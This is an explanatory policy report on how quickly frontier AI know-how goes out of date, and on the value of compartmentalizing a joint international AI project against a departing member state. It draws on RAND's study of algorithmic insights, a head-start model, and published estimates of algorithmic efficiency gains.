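# How quickly frontier AI know-how goes out of date, and what protecting it from a departing member state is worth

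## What would a state take with it when it leaves a joint AI project?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Private companies have built nearly all of them, each with its own researchers, computing hardware and trade secrets. In a joint international AI project, several governments would share the cost, pool hardware and staff, and decide together what to build and who may use it. If a member left, perhaps because it fell out with its partners or thought it would do better alone, its researchers would take home what they had learned. The project can limit that loss in advance through compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the knowledge their work requires. Compartmentalization slows research, so its value depends on how long the protected knowledge stays valuable.

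### Proposals for a joint project

A joint AI project is usually called a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together. People use the name loosely. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers both a project that develops AI in phases, halting when a member raises a serious safety concern, and one that only supplies computing power to large research efforts. It also mentions the International Space Station and the fusion reactor ITER as models. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, proposed merging the existing frontier efforts into a single secure and transparent project. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, with its members enforcing a moratorium on all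 other advanced development. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can.) The paper sets aside whether governments would accept this arrangement.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on a commercial precedent, Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to own a global satellite communications system. A later draft, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), describes such a project in enough detail to show where its knowledge would be held. The suggested founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would invest in the project and stop training frontier models outside it, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. One or more existing AI companies would develop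 the models under contract. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding states, and every founder's leadership would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt each model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), give every founder a part, and require two-thirds of them to agree before anyone could decrypt the whole.

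The kill switches and divided weights are meant to stop a member, chiefly the United States, from seizing the project's machines and models, but they don't stop people from taking home what they know. The contracting arrangement might limit that loss, though it wasn't designed to. A member whose citizens never work at the contracted company would have paid into the project but have very little know-how to take home, while the country where the company has its offices would keep nearly everything.

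No joint project of states appears to be training frontier models today. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative, which the French presidency announced on 2 December. According to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland started it with the European Commission and will pool public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory. The laboratory will be non-profit. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) puts the private commitments at €800 million over five years, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion. Telecompaper also reports that the laboratory will work on frontier models and expects to open in the second quarter of 2027, so it has not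 yet produced any know-how that a departing member could take.

Two other ventures come up in the same discussions, but neither involves states building a model together. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) describes as a body for international cooperation and governance. Project Tapestry does aim to build a shared frontier model, but AI Productivity's *AI Alliance Launches Project Tapestry to Build Frontier AI Through Global Coalition* lists its participants as universities and national research programmes, with no treaty between governments behind them. So there is no record of a state leaving a joint frontier AI project. The evidence has to come from related cases such as theft, the hiring away of staff, and departures from older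 technology programmes, all of which differ from a member's exit in important ways.

### What there is to carry

Developers build a frontier model in stages. They first collect data, mostly text and code, and remove duplicates and rubbish. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict the next fragment of that text, and each wrong guess leads to a small adjustment of its weights. Repeating this trillions of times takes an enormous amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent through worked examples, feedback and practice on tasks. In deployment, engineers run the finished model for users and try to make each answer cheap, fast and good.

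The work leaves behind five things that a departing member might want.

| | What it is | How it could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One very large file per model | Only as a copy |
| Code | The software for data processing, training and deployment | As a copy; staff can rewrite some parts from memory |
| Data | Collections far too large to memorise | As a copy; staff remember which sources and filters worked |
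| Algorithmic insights | Techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems cheaper to build or more capable | In people's heads, in notes, in code |
| Pipeline experience | The practical skill of running a whole training effort, from data preparation through large training runs to evaluation | In people's heads |

A project that plans for departures can do a lot to protect the first three by keeping the files on its own servers, logging every access and closing a departing member's accounts on the day it gives notice. This is harder when the member hosts one of the project's data centres, which is presumably the reason for measures like Forethought's kill switches. But in an orderly exit, the member leaves with the insights and experience and without the files. Experience is distinct from insights because an engineer can know every technique a project uses without ever having kept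 a training run alive for weeks while chips failed and the model's error suddenly shot up.

Some of the most valuable insights can be stated in a sentence. In 2022, for example, researchers reported that with a fixed amount of training compute, developers get a better model by training a smaller one on more data than had been customary. Establishing this took a long series of expensive training runs, but anyone who has heard it can apply it to the next model without taking any files, and no exit procedure will make them forget it. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. For example, they think the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, could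 have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Secrecy agreements protect a joint project between states less than they protect a company. A company can sue a former employee who takes a trade secret to a competitor, but a joint project would have to rely on the courts of the country that had just left, whose government would probably be the former staff member's new employer.

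### RAND's account of algorithmic insights

The RAND study is the most careful attempt so far to describe this kind of knowledge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on the literature and on a May 2025 workshop with twenty experts, mostly in AI research and security. They studied theft, leakage and unauthorised copying. A departing member does none of these, since its people learned what they know lawfully, as part of their jobs, so applying the study to an exit extends it beyond its original subject. Its description of the knowledge carries over well, but its description of the threat applies only partly.

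The term "algorithmic insight" covers any new technique or design know-how that materially improves AI systems, for example by making them more efficient, better performing or easier to deploy. It includes both the idea and its implementation. It excludes computing hardware, raw datasets and the weights of finished models, although the weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. It also excludes what everybody in the field already knows, unless a developer has built that knowledge into a proprietary implementation.

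The study sorts insights by the stage at which they apply. Pre-training and training-time insights concern how to design the network, adjust its weights, select data, and plan large runs. They include the transformer, the many tricks for fitting a large model into limited memory, and the mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of a network work on any given input. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, these insights have historically brought large and durable gains, and research teams often have to share them widely to use them. This is a problem for a joint project, because a departing member could take insights of lasting value with it.

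Post-training insights improve an existing model, usually at low cost. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper to run or better at its work. Quantization, for example, saves memory by storing the weights with less numerical precision. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. A departing state with modest hardware might gain more from these two categories than from the first, because it could apply them to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and skip the cost of pre-training. The RAND study makes a similar point about small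 teams and individuals.

Within each category, some insights are much easier to protect than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that affect this. The first is size and complexity, since a training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code is much harder to take away than a few lines of pseudocode. The second is access, meaning how many people need the insight to do their jobs. The third is medium and location, since an insight may be in a design document, in source code, in a slide deck or only in someone's memory, and is often in several of these at once. The fourth is observability, or how much outsiders can work out from the finished system's behaviour.

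The medium matters less for a departing member than for a thief. A thief needs different methods to break into a server and to recruit an employee, whereas the member's own staff have already read the documents. Access matters most when a member leaves, and the project controls it directly. Observability makes secrets harder to keep from outsiders, but it also makes a departure less damaging, because if rivals can infer a technique from the public product, the departing member gains no advantage over them from knowing it.

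The value of an insight also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how easily it carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. Shelf life is how long it gives its holder an advantage, which ends when better methods supersede the insight or other people discover it for themselves, whichever comes first. These events can be years apart. The transformer has stayed in use since 2017, but its inventors published it at once and so had no secret to keep. A workaround for a fault in one generation of chips might stay secret permanently but become worthless when the next generation arrives. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give no figures for particular insights, and say only that some innovations give an advantage for weeks while others might keep their unique value for years.

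### How compartments work

The RAND study illustrates compartmentalization with an invented company. One team has developed a training recipe that reaches a given level of capability with far less compute than competitors need. Dr. Chen, who chooses training data on another team, wants to know how the recipe's compute savings depend on the mix of data. In a company without compartments, she asks a colleague, who pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. In a company with a simple need-to-know rule, her manager asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how the savings vary with the data, so Dr. Chen can do her work without seeing the recipe. The study's stricter arrangements, which go as far as putting the teams in separate buildings, follow the same principle but cost much more.

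Suppose the company is a joint project and Dr. Chen's government withdraws. Her country gets the recipe unless the project uses compartments, in which case it gets only a summary. From the summary, it learns that a better recipe exists and roughly how that recipe behaves, but not how to make it.

In the RAND study, the adversary is an intruder who must break into each compartment or recruit someone inside it, so learning everything gets harder as the number of compartments grows. A member state, however, has people in many compartments from the start. If one of Dr. Chen's compatriots works on the training team, separating that team from Dr. Chen's achieves little, because the two can compare notes once they are home. The state takes with it everything its people know between them. Compartments in a joint project therefore protect against a departure only where they are also divided partly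 by nationality, with some closed to citizens of certain members. That is much harder to ask of a partner than ordinary discretion.

### Two views of what the walls are worth

On one view, a leaver's knowledge is stale within months, so walls inside the project protect little. Methods improve quickly. The RAND study cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A departing team learns nothing more from its former colleagues as they carry on, while outsiders find many of the same techniques through their own research, from published papers or by hiring people who know them. The leaver also needs chips, data and engineers before it can use what it knows, and its knowledge ages while it assembles them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not hold this view, but they accept that a training recipe is worth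 little to someone who cannot carry it out. On this view, the loss from a departure is modest and shrinks with time, whereas the walls would hinder the project's work every day, whether or not any member ever leaves, because researchers like Dr. Chen have to wait for a summary and then choose data for a recipe they do not understand.

The opposing view is that the best insights stay useful after the model they were first used for is obsolete. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a "generative advantage". A model's weights can be used at once but provide only that model, while a better training method can be applied to successive generations of models and adapted to the new holder's own hardware, which in some respects makes it worth more than any single model. Advocates of strict secrecy add that the leading companies now publish far less of their research than they once did, so outsiders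 should take longer to make the same discoveries and a secret should stay valuable for longer. They also think restricting access need not slow everyone down, because few people have to know exactly how a given breakthrough works, even if many need the general idea.

The RAND study cites DeepSeek as evidence that insights can make up for scarce hardware. The Chinese developer's V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks, and public reports suggest that it used about a tenth of the compute. (The often-quoted $5.6 million covered only V3's final training run, and outside analysts put the company's total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion.) This precedent is encouraging for a departing state with fewer chips than the project it has left. But DeepSeek came close to the frontier without ever having belonged to a joint project, partly by distillation from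 reasoning models, so it could equally be cited as evidence that frontier know-how has a short shelf life.

The two camps disagree about RLHF in the same way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine an adversary that had obtained its core techniques before they were published. That adversary would have had no model to deploy, but it could have made every language model it trained afterwards much more usable, and the benefit would have compounded with each generation. But RLHF's developers published the method in 2017, about five years before the chatbots that made it famous. It remained useful throughout that time, even though anyone could learn it from the paper.

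## How does know-how lose its value, and how can the loss be calculated?

Knowledge can stay useful after it stops being secret, as RLHF did for years after its developers published it. The use value of a piece of knowledge is what it is worth to someone building AI, regardless of who else has it. Its exclusive value is what it is worth because others lack it, and secrecy protects only this value. For example, the transformer has been public since 2017, and *FlashAttention-4* still calls it "ubiquitous". Its use value is enormous, because a developer who had to do without it would be badly handicapped. But a project that hid it from its members today would protect nothing, since they could look it up in a textbook.

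People who say that a departing member's knowledge will soon be stale might mean that it will no longer work well, or that everyone else will have it too. In the second case, the leaver can still build good models with what it knows, but no more cheaply than a country that was never in the project. The compartments would have delayed the leaver only until the knowledge spread outside the project.

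### What ends an advantage

An insight's shelf life ends when a better method replaces it or outsiders discover it. New hardware can also end it by making a carefully tuned implementation useless. These events affect the two kinds of value differently.

| Cause | Effect on use value | Effect on exclusive value |
|---|---|---|
| A better method replaces the old one | Falls for anyone who has the new method | Disappears against rivals who have the new method |
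| Outsiders find or publish the method | None | Disappears |
| New hardware arrives | The tuned code loses value on new chips and keeps it on old ones; the idea behind it may survive | Falls along with the use value |

Whether a departing state's know-how is out of date depends on who finds a better method and whom the state is competing with. If outside researchers publish the method, the state's old secret gives it no advantage over anyone. If the project finds it after the exit and keeps it secret, the state falls behind its former partners but stays ahead of everyone who was never a member.

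FlashAttention shows how an implementation loses value as hardware changes and methods improve. It speeds up attention, the transformer's core operation, in which the model works out how strongly each fragment of text bears on the others. It does this by reducing how often the chip reads and writes its memory. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) reported that the previous version used only 35% of the capacity of Nvidia's newer H100 chip. Reworking the code for that chip made it 1.5 to 2 times as fast and got utilization up to 75%. Then the industry moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Blackwell B200 multiplies matrices 2.25 times as fast as the H100, but its shared memory is no faster and it has no more of the special units that compute exponentials, according to the summary of *FlashAttention-4* on co-author Tri Dao's website. The bottleneck had moved, so Zadouri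 and colleagues redesigned the code again. By September 2026, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, had beaten that version by an average of 7.3% on the same chip, although theirs was slightly slower on one of the four kinds of computation they tested.

The idea of saving memory traffic remained useful throughout, though each piece of tuned code was the best available only briefly. Jay Shah is an author of all three papers, which suggests that the skill of tuning code for a chip also keeps its value better than the code does. FlashAttention was always public, so it never had exclusive value, but a project's secret code would presumably age in the same way.

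How long such code stays useful depends on how long people keep using the chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and hardware, looked at five chip designs from Nvidia's V100 onward. The median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. A departing member that keeps one of the project's data centres might run the old chips for longer than that, and its engineers' knowledge of how to tune them would stay useful. Much of that knowledge would be useless from the first day if the member had to buy another make of chip.

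### A model of the head start

The effect of outsiders catching up is simple enough to calculate. The model that follows is an original illustration rather than a published result.

Suppose the project's algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training compute it needs to reach a given level of performance, grows by a factor of g each year. Suppose also that capable outsiders know today what the project knew L months ago. L is the public lag. On the day a member leaves, its staff know what the project knows, so outsiders are L months behind them. The leaver's head start, which is its advantage over outsiders who were never in the project, is then

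g^(L/12)

in compute. A head start of 1.44x, for example, means that an outsider needs 44% more training compute to get the same model. After the exit the leaver learns nothing more from the project, while the outsiders continue to catch up. After t months they know what the project knew L − t months before the exit, so the head start has shrunk to

g^((L−t)/12)

and it reaches 1, which is no advantage at all, when t = L. From then on the leaver may as well use public methods like everybody else.

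The illustration uses 3 and 20 as values for g. Scher and Thiergart (2024) quote an estimate of about 3x a year in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and 20 represents a much faster pace. The values for L are 4 and 12 months. Epoch AI reports in *Data Insights* that open-weight models lag closed models by 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities, which falls between those two values. That lag is between finished models, so it is only a rough guide to the gap in know-how.

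| Yearly progress and public lag | At exit | After 2 months | After 4 months | After 8 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 3, L = 4 months | 1.44x | 1.20x | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| g = 20, L = 4 months | 2.7x | 1.6x | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| g = 3, L = 12 months | 3x | 2.5x | 2.1x | 1.44x | 1x |
| g = 20, L = 12 months | 20x | 12x | 7.4x | 2.7x | 1x |

For a given lag, faster progress gives a departing member a larger head start but does not change how long it lasts, which depends only on the lag. Each month of lead is worth more, but the leaver also loses the advantage faster, at about 9% a month when g is 3 and 22% a month when g is 20. Fast progress therefore does not necessarily mean that secrets are short-lived. If the field moves fast but outsiders take a year to learn what the project knows, a departing member has a very large advantage for most of that year.

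The lag also matters more than the pace if we count both the size of the head start and how long it lasts. One way to do this is to add up the head start month by month until it runs out, using a logarithmic scale so that going from 1x to 2x counts the same as going from 2x to 4x. The total is proportional to the logarithm of g and to the square of L. Raising g from 3 to 20 makes the total about 2.7 times as large, while raising L from 4 to 12 months makes it nine times as large.

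A rival can also overcome a head start by spending more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. At that rate, ordinary growth in compute would match a 1.44x head start in less than three months, a 3x head start in about eight months, and a 20x head start in nearly two years. Only the 20x head start would be hard for a well-funded competitor to make up.

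A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. A departing member that had to build one before its first large training run would have no head start left when that run began, in any of the four cases. So these numbers matter mostly for members that already own a lot of hardware or can rent it quickly.

### Where the model is too simple

A single value of L hides large differences between insights. Suppose a project's 3x lead comes from two secrets worth 1.73x each, and outsiders find one after three months and the other after three years. The leaver's head start drops to 1.73x after three months and stays there until the end of the third year. With a single lag of twelve months, the calculated head start would fall from 3x on the day of exit to nothing a year later. That estimate is too low for the first three months, too high for the next three, and too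 low after that, and it leaves out the last two years of the leaver's 1.73x advantage. A project that knew which of its secrets would last longest would do better to guard those closely than to apply the same rule to everything.

Progress also comes in jumps. If a project makes one large discovery every couple of years and little progress in between, a member that leaves just after a discovery takes far more with it than one that leaves just before. Because members can choose when to leave, a smooth curve probably understates what a member that timed its exit would take.

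A third problem is that the leaver's own researchers will keep working. Suppose outsiders triple their efficiency every year and the leaver, building on what it knows, doubles its own. The head start then lasts 2.7 times as long as the public lag, or almost 11 months when L is 4 and about 32 months when L is 12. If the leaver matched the outsiders' pace, it would never lose its head start. That seems unlikely for one country working alone against the whole field, but the leaver can also read what outsiders publish. Where a public method improves something that the project's secret methods don't touch, the leaver can combine the two and stay ahead for longer than L months.

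A departing state could also sell or transfer its knowledge to somebody better equipped to use it, perhaps in exchange for chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the same point about someone who steals an insight but lacks the resources to use it. If the state did this, the project's loss would depend on the buyer's resources, which may be much larger than the leaver's, so one small country's head start would be a poor measure of the loss.

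Finally, the model assumes that the leaver's staff know everything. Compartments would reduce what they know and so shrink the leaver's head start at exit. If the hidden insights were typical ones, the head start would still run out at about the same time. To make it run out sooner, the project would have to hide the insights that outsiders would take longest to find.

### Keeping up with the frontier, or reaching a fixed goal

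A head start measures a departing state's position relative to its competitors. But a government might leave to build something in particular, such as a model that finds software flaws as well as the project's current one does. Old know-how can be good enough for a fixed goal like this even if it is worthless for keeping up with the frontier, much as a bomb built to a 1940s design would still explode.

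*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) offers a model that applies to both goals. The paper is about companies and individual developers, so applying it to a departing state extends its argument. In the model, money buys computing operations, and those operations produce performance. Better hardware lets the same money buy more operations, and better algorithms let the same operations produce a better model. The paper calls the combined efficiency of these two steps compute investment efficiency. As it grows, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it, which the paper calls the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which benefits the biggest spenders too, and the paper calls this the performance effect.

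Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large developer, a mid-sized one and an individual, all with fixed budgets, and a "Capability X" that requires a certain level of performance. At first none of them can reach it. As efficiency improves, the large developer reaches it first, then the mid-sized one, and finally the individual. By then the large developer has moved on to much more capable models. A departing member with a moderate budget is in the position of the mid-sized developer. It will eventually reach Capability X with or without the project's secrets, but will probably still be behind the project when it does.

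The basic version of the model assumes that every developer gets the same methods at the same time. Pilz and colleagues then drop this assumption, because the leading companies' advances now spread mainly through leaks, parallel discovery and employees who change jobs. A member's exit would also spread know-how, potentially a lot of it, because a whole national team would move at once.

Pilz and colleagues also describe cases in which being behind stops mattering. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further progress is worth almost nothing, and latecomers catch up. A departing state can obtain a capability with a ceiling like this in full using an old method. In zero-sum contests, however, being behind still matters. A trading firm profits from being slightly faster than its rivals however fast they all are, and much military competition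 presumably works the same way. A government that wants that kind of edge has little use for a method that everyone else has already improved on.

The cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has fallen steeply. Pilz and colleagues cite figures showing that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), estimated that OpenAI spent about $43,000 in 2019 to train GPT-2, an early language model. Karpathy could beat its score on a set of 22 tests for about $73, roughly 600 times less, which means the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Many of the improvements came from a public project in which volunteers compete to train small models faster. None of this required OpenAI's internal knowledge from 2019, which would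 have helped very little.

### Cheaper chips and an old recipe

Even if nobody improves the recipe, better chips make it cheaper to carry out. Scher and Thiergart assumed that computing power per dollar grows by about 1.3x a year, which is too low for recent years. Epoch AI has since calculated that the performance buyers of AI chips got per dollar, after inflation, grew by an average of about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), a rate that doubles it in about 1.7 years. It rose by only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as Blackwell chips took over the market.

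The older figure is still reasonable for the long run. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, again roughly 1.3x a year. There is some reason to expect the recent pace to slow, because part of the past gain came from doing arithmetic with 8 or 4 bits per number instead of 32, and Epoch AI thinks little more can be gained this way.

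The supply of chips is growing faster than their cost-effectiveness. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly 6x. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown but can't yet distinguish it from a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. A larger supply does not necessarily make access easier for a departing member. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. In a separate analysis of a possible shortage, Epoch AI expects the price of access to frontier capabilities to rise even as efficiency improves.

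A member that left on bad terms might also face export controls, which can cancel several years of hardware progress. In Epoch AI's data for 2025, the H20, which Nvidia sold to China, gave about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, while Nvidia's GB300 gave more than twice the H100's. A buyer limited to the H20 got about a seventh as much computing power for the same money as a GB300 buyer. At a growth rate of 49% a year, making up that difference takes almost five years.

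Suppose a leaver can buy chips at normal prices and has a recipe for a model that costs $100 million to train, about what GPT-4 reportedly cost. The table gives the cost of reaching the same performance three years later. Its last column assumes public methods improve 3x a year and the leaver can add every improvement to its own recipe.

| Yearly gain in computing power per dollar | Old recipe, newer chips | Newer chips and better public methods |
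|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (long-run trend) | $46 million | $1.7 million |
| 1.49x (trend since 2023) | $30 million | $1.1 million |

These figures are rough because they treat the whole cost of the run as computing cost, although salaries don't fall when chips improve, and because they rely on the chips' theoretical peak speed. But better accounting wouldn't change the pattern much. At the recent rate, three years of hardware progress cut the cost by a factor of about 3.3, and three years of public research cut it by a factor of 27. Most of the saving comes from knowledge that anybody can get, and only a small part of it has to do with the leaver's time in the project.

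Suppose that outsiders were twelve months behind the project when the member left, and that g is 3. On the day of the exit, an outsider would have to spend $300 million to train a model that the leaver can train for $100 million, so the secret is worth $200 million to anyone who wants that model immediately. Three years later, with chips improving at the recent rate, the outsider needs only about $3.4 million. The leaver can use the same public methods, so it never has to pay more than the outsider. If everything it took from the project still improves on the public methods, it pays $1.1 million. The secret now saves it at most a little over $2 million, a negligible sum for a government.

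For a state with a small budget, it is more natural to measure the advantage in time. A leaver that can spend only $20 million would have to wait about four years for the capability if it relied on its old recipe and better chips alone. An outsider with the same budget, using public methods and better chips, would need about 22 months, so a leaver that kept to its old recipe would be slower than a country that had never joined. If the leaver can add all the public improvements to what it knows, it needs about 13 months. A twelve-month lead in methods therefore gives it the capability at most about nine months before the outsider. The gain is shorter than the lead because cheaper chips help the outsider close the gap.

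The value of a nine-month delay depends on the capability. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the largest developers can use their stronger models to prepare defences before a dangerous capability spreads, for instance by finding and repairing software flaws that weaker models would later exploit. In that case, nine months could do a lot of good. In biotechnology, they think attackers may have a lasting advantage even when defenders have better models. Delay would still postpone the harm there, but the project might make little progress on defences in the extra time.

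## How fast is algorithmic efficiency improving?

The head-start examples used yearly gains of 3x and 20x, but published estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains vary even more, from about 1.6x to about 60x a year among those discussed here. Depending on which estimate is right, a developer with a year-old recipe would need anywhere from 60% more training compute to sixty times as much as one with the latest methods. Some of this spread comes from poor data, but much of it comes from researchers measuring different things under the same name.

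For a departing member, the most important distinction is between catch-up progress and frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. This is the relevant rate for a member with a fixed goal. Frontier progress is the part of the improvement in the most capable models that comes from better algorithms rather than more compute. If the member wants to keep up with the frontier, this rate matters more.

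### How researchers measure the rate

The usual methods of estimating algorithmic progress require the training compute, capability and release date of each model in a dataset, as Anson Ho explained in a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI. Developers often keep the compute secret. Capability is hard to track over many years because models soon get nearly everything right on any given test, and researchers have to move on to a harder one.

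Ho calls the simpler method "lines on a graph". The researcher picks a level of capability, then finds the first model that reached it and each later model that did so with less compute than any before it. A line through these models gives the rate of catch-up progress. If one model reaches a certain score with 10^25 FLOP and another reaches it a year later with 10^24, the rate is 10x a year. The researcher can instead assume an equation that links compute, date and capability, fit it to all the models at once, and calculate the rate from it. This uses more of the data but gives a wrong answer if the equation is wrong.

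The first method is very sensitive to the chosen level. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu applied it to image classifiers. With a target of 60% accuracy, the compute needed halved every 7.7 months, an efficiency gain of about 3x a year. With a target of 88%, it halved every 0.67 months, which would be a gain of more than 200,000x a year. The second figure isn't credible, because a trend line fitted to only a few models can be very inaccurate.

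The word "algorithmic" is also a little misleading. Better training data reduces the compute a model needs, as better algorithms do, and most datasets can't separate the two. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a rate of 10x a year would make the newer model about a million times more efficient. Their designs don't look different enough to explain that, and Ho suspects that better data accounts for much of it. Distillation can also greatly reduce training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher model's capability with only 3% of the teacher's training compute. But distillation only works if someone has already trained the teacher.

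### Where the figure of 3x comes from

The most familiar estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 and had enough information to use about 231. Their measure of capability was how well each model predicted the next fragment of text in three standard collections, two taken from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. They started from a known scaling law:

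L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's prediction error, N is its number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no model could remove, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues let the effective values of N and D grow exponentially with the publication date, so a model from 2022 counts as larger than one from 2016 with the same number of parameters. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is the sum of the two growth rates.

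After testing around 90 versions of this equation on data they had held back, they found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year, usually rounded up to 3x, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a matching range of roughly 2x to 6x a year, citing a 2024 study.

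The true uncertainty is larger. When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues pooled their ten best statistical models, the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. Epoch AI has since recalculated it with updated data and now gives 1.5x to 64x a year around the same central figure, which means a halving time of 2 to about 20 months. Ho also concedes that one of the models assumed every laboratory had equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill, who works on the same questions, argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

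The estimate also covers only pre-training and stops in 2023, so it leaves out nearly everything developers have since learned about post-training. Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the rate implies a 22,000-fold saving, but Ho and colleagues found no saving of even 10,000-fold in their data. Such a saving would be hard to observe because early researchers didn't train enormous models with early methods, so the long-run figure is an extrapolation.

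They also split the data at various years to check whether progress had sped up. The rates before and after the split differed markedly only when the split was at the start of 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, so the data give no strong evidence of a general acceleration before 2023.

### One scale for many tests

Predicting Wikipedia text says little about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and which became common from late 2024. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. They gave each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty, which makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. They then assumed that

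C = k log F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability additional compute buys and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they needed families of models that a developer had trained in several sizes with the same recipe. Only three families had enough data. All were from Meta's Llama series, with four models each, and their average k was 0.168. Among models that were the most capable at release, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in compute is then e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x.

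The result depends heavily on k and rests on only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4x a year, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x. Including the uncertainty within each family, the range is 1x to 50x a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it.

Among the models with the best methods at each date, algorithmic efficiency improved about 9x a year, with a range of 3x to 40x. These are not always the most capable models, since a developer can build a top model with mediocre methods and a lot of compute.

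In the paper's appendix, the same team used one collection of scores and got central estimates from 2.7x to 20x, depending on the method. Estimating k from all models instead of the three families gave 2.7x for the most capable models and 3.5x for the most efficient. A simple regression gave 20x. Drawing lines on a graph gave anything from 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, used a different measure of capability: how long a person would need to do the tasks that a model can complete. It estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.5x a year.

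### Scher's catch-up estimate and its critics

The much faster figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. For every five points on the index, Scher drew a trend line through the models released since 2023 that had reached that level with the least training compute. In the median trend, the compute needed fell by 16x a year. An average weighted by Scher's confidence in each line was almost 60x. After considering other evidence too, Scher estimated 20x for the coming year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

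Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show how such a rate can arise. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better on most tests, and took about a tenth of the compute to train. At that pace, the training compute needed would fall roughly 40x a year. But the newer model reasons at length and costs more to run on the same questions, so some of the expense has moved from training to use.

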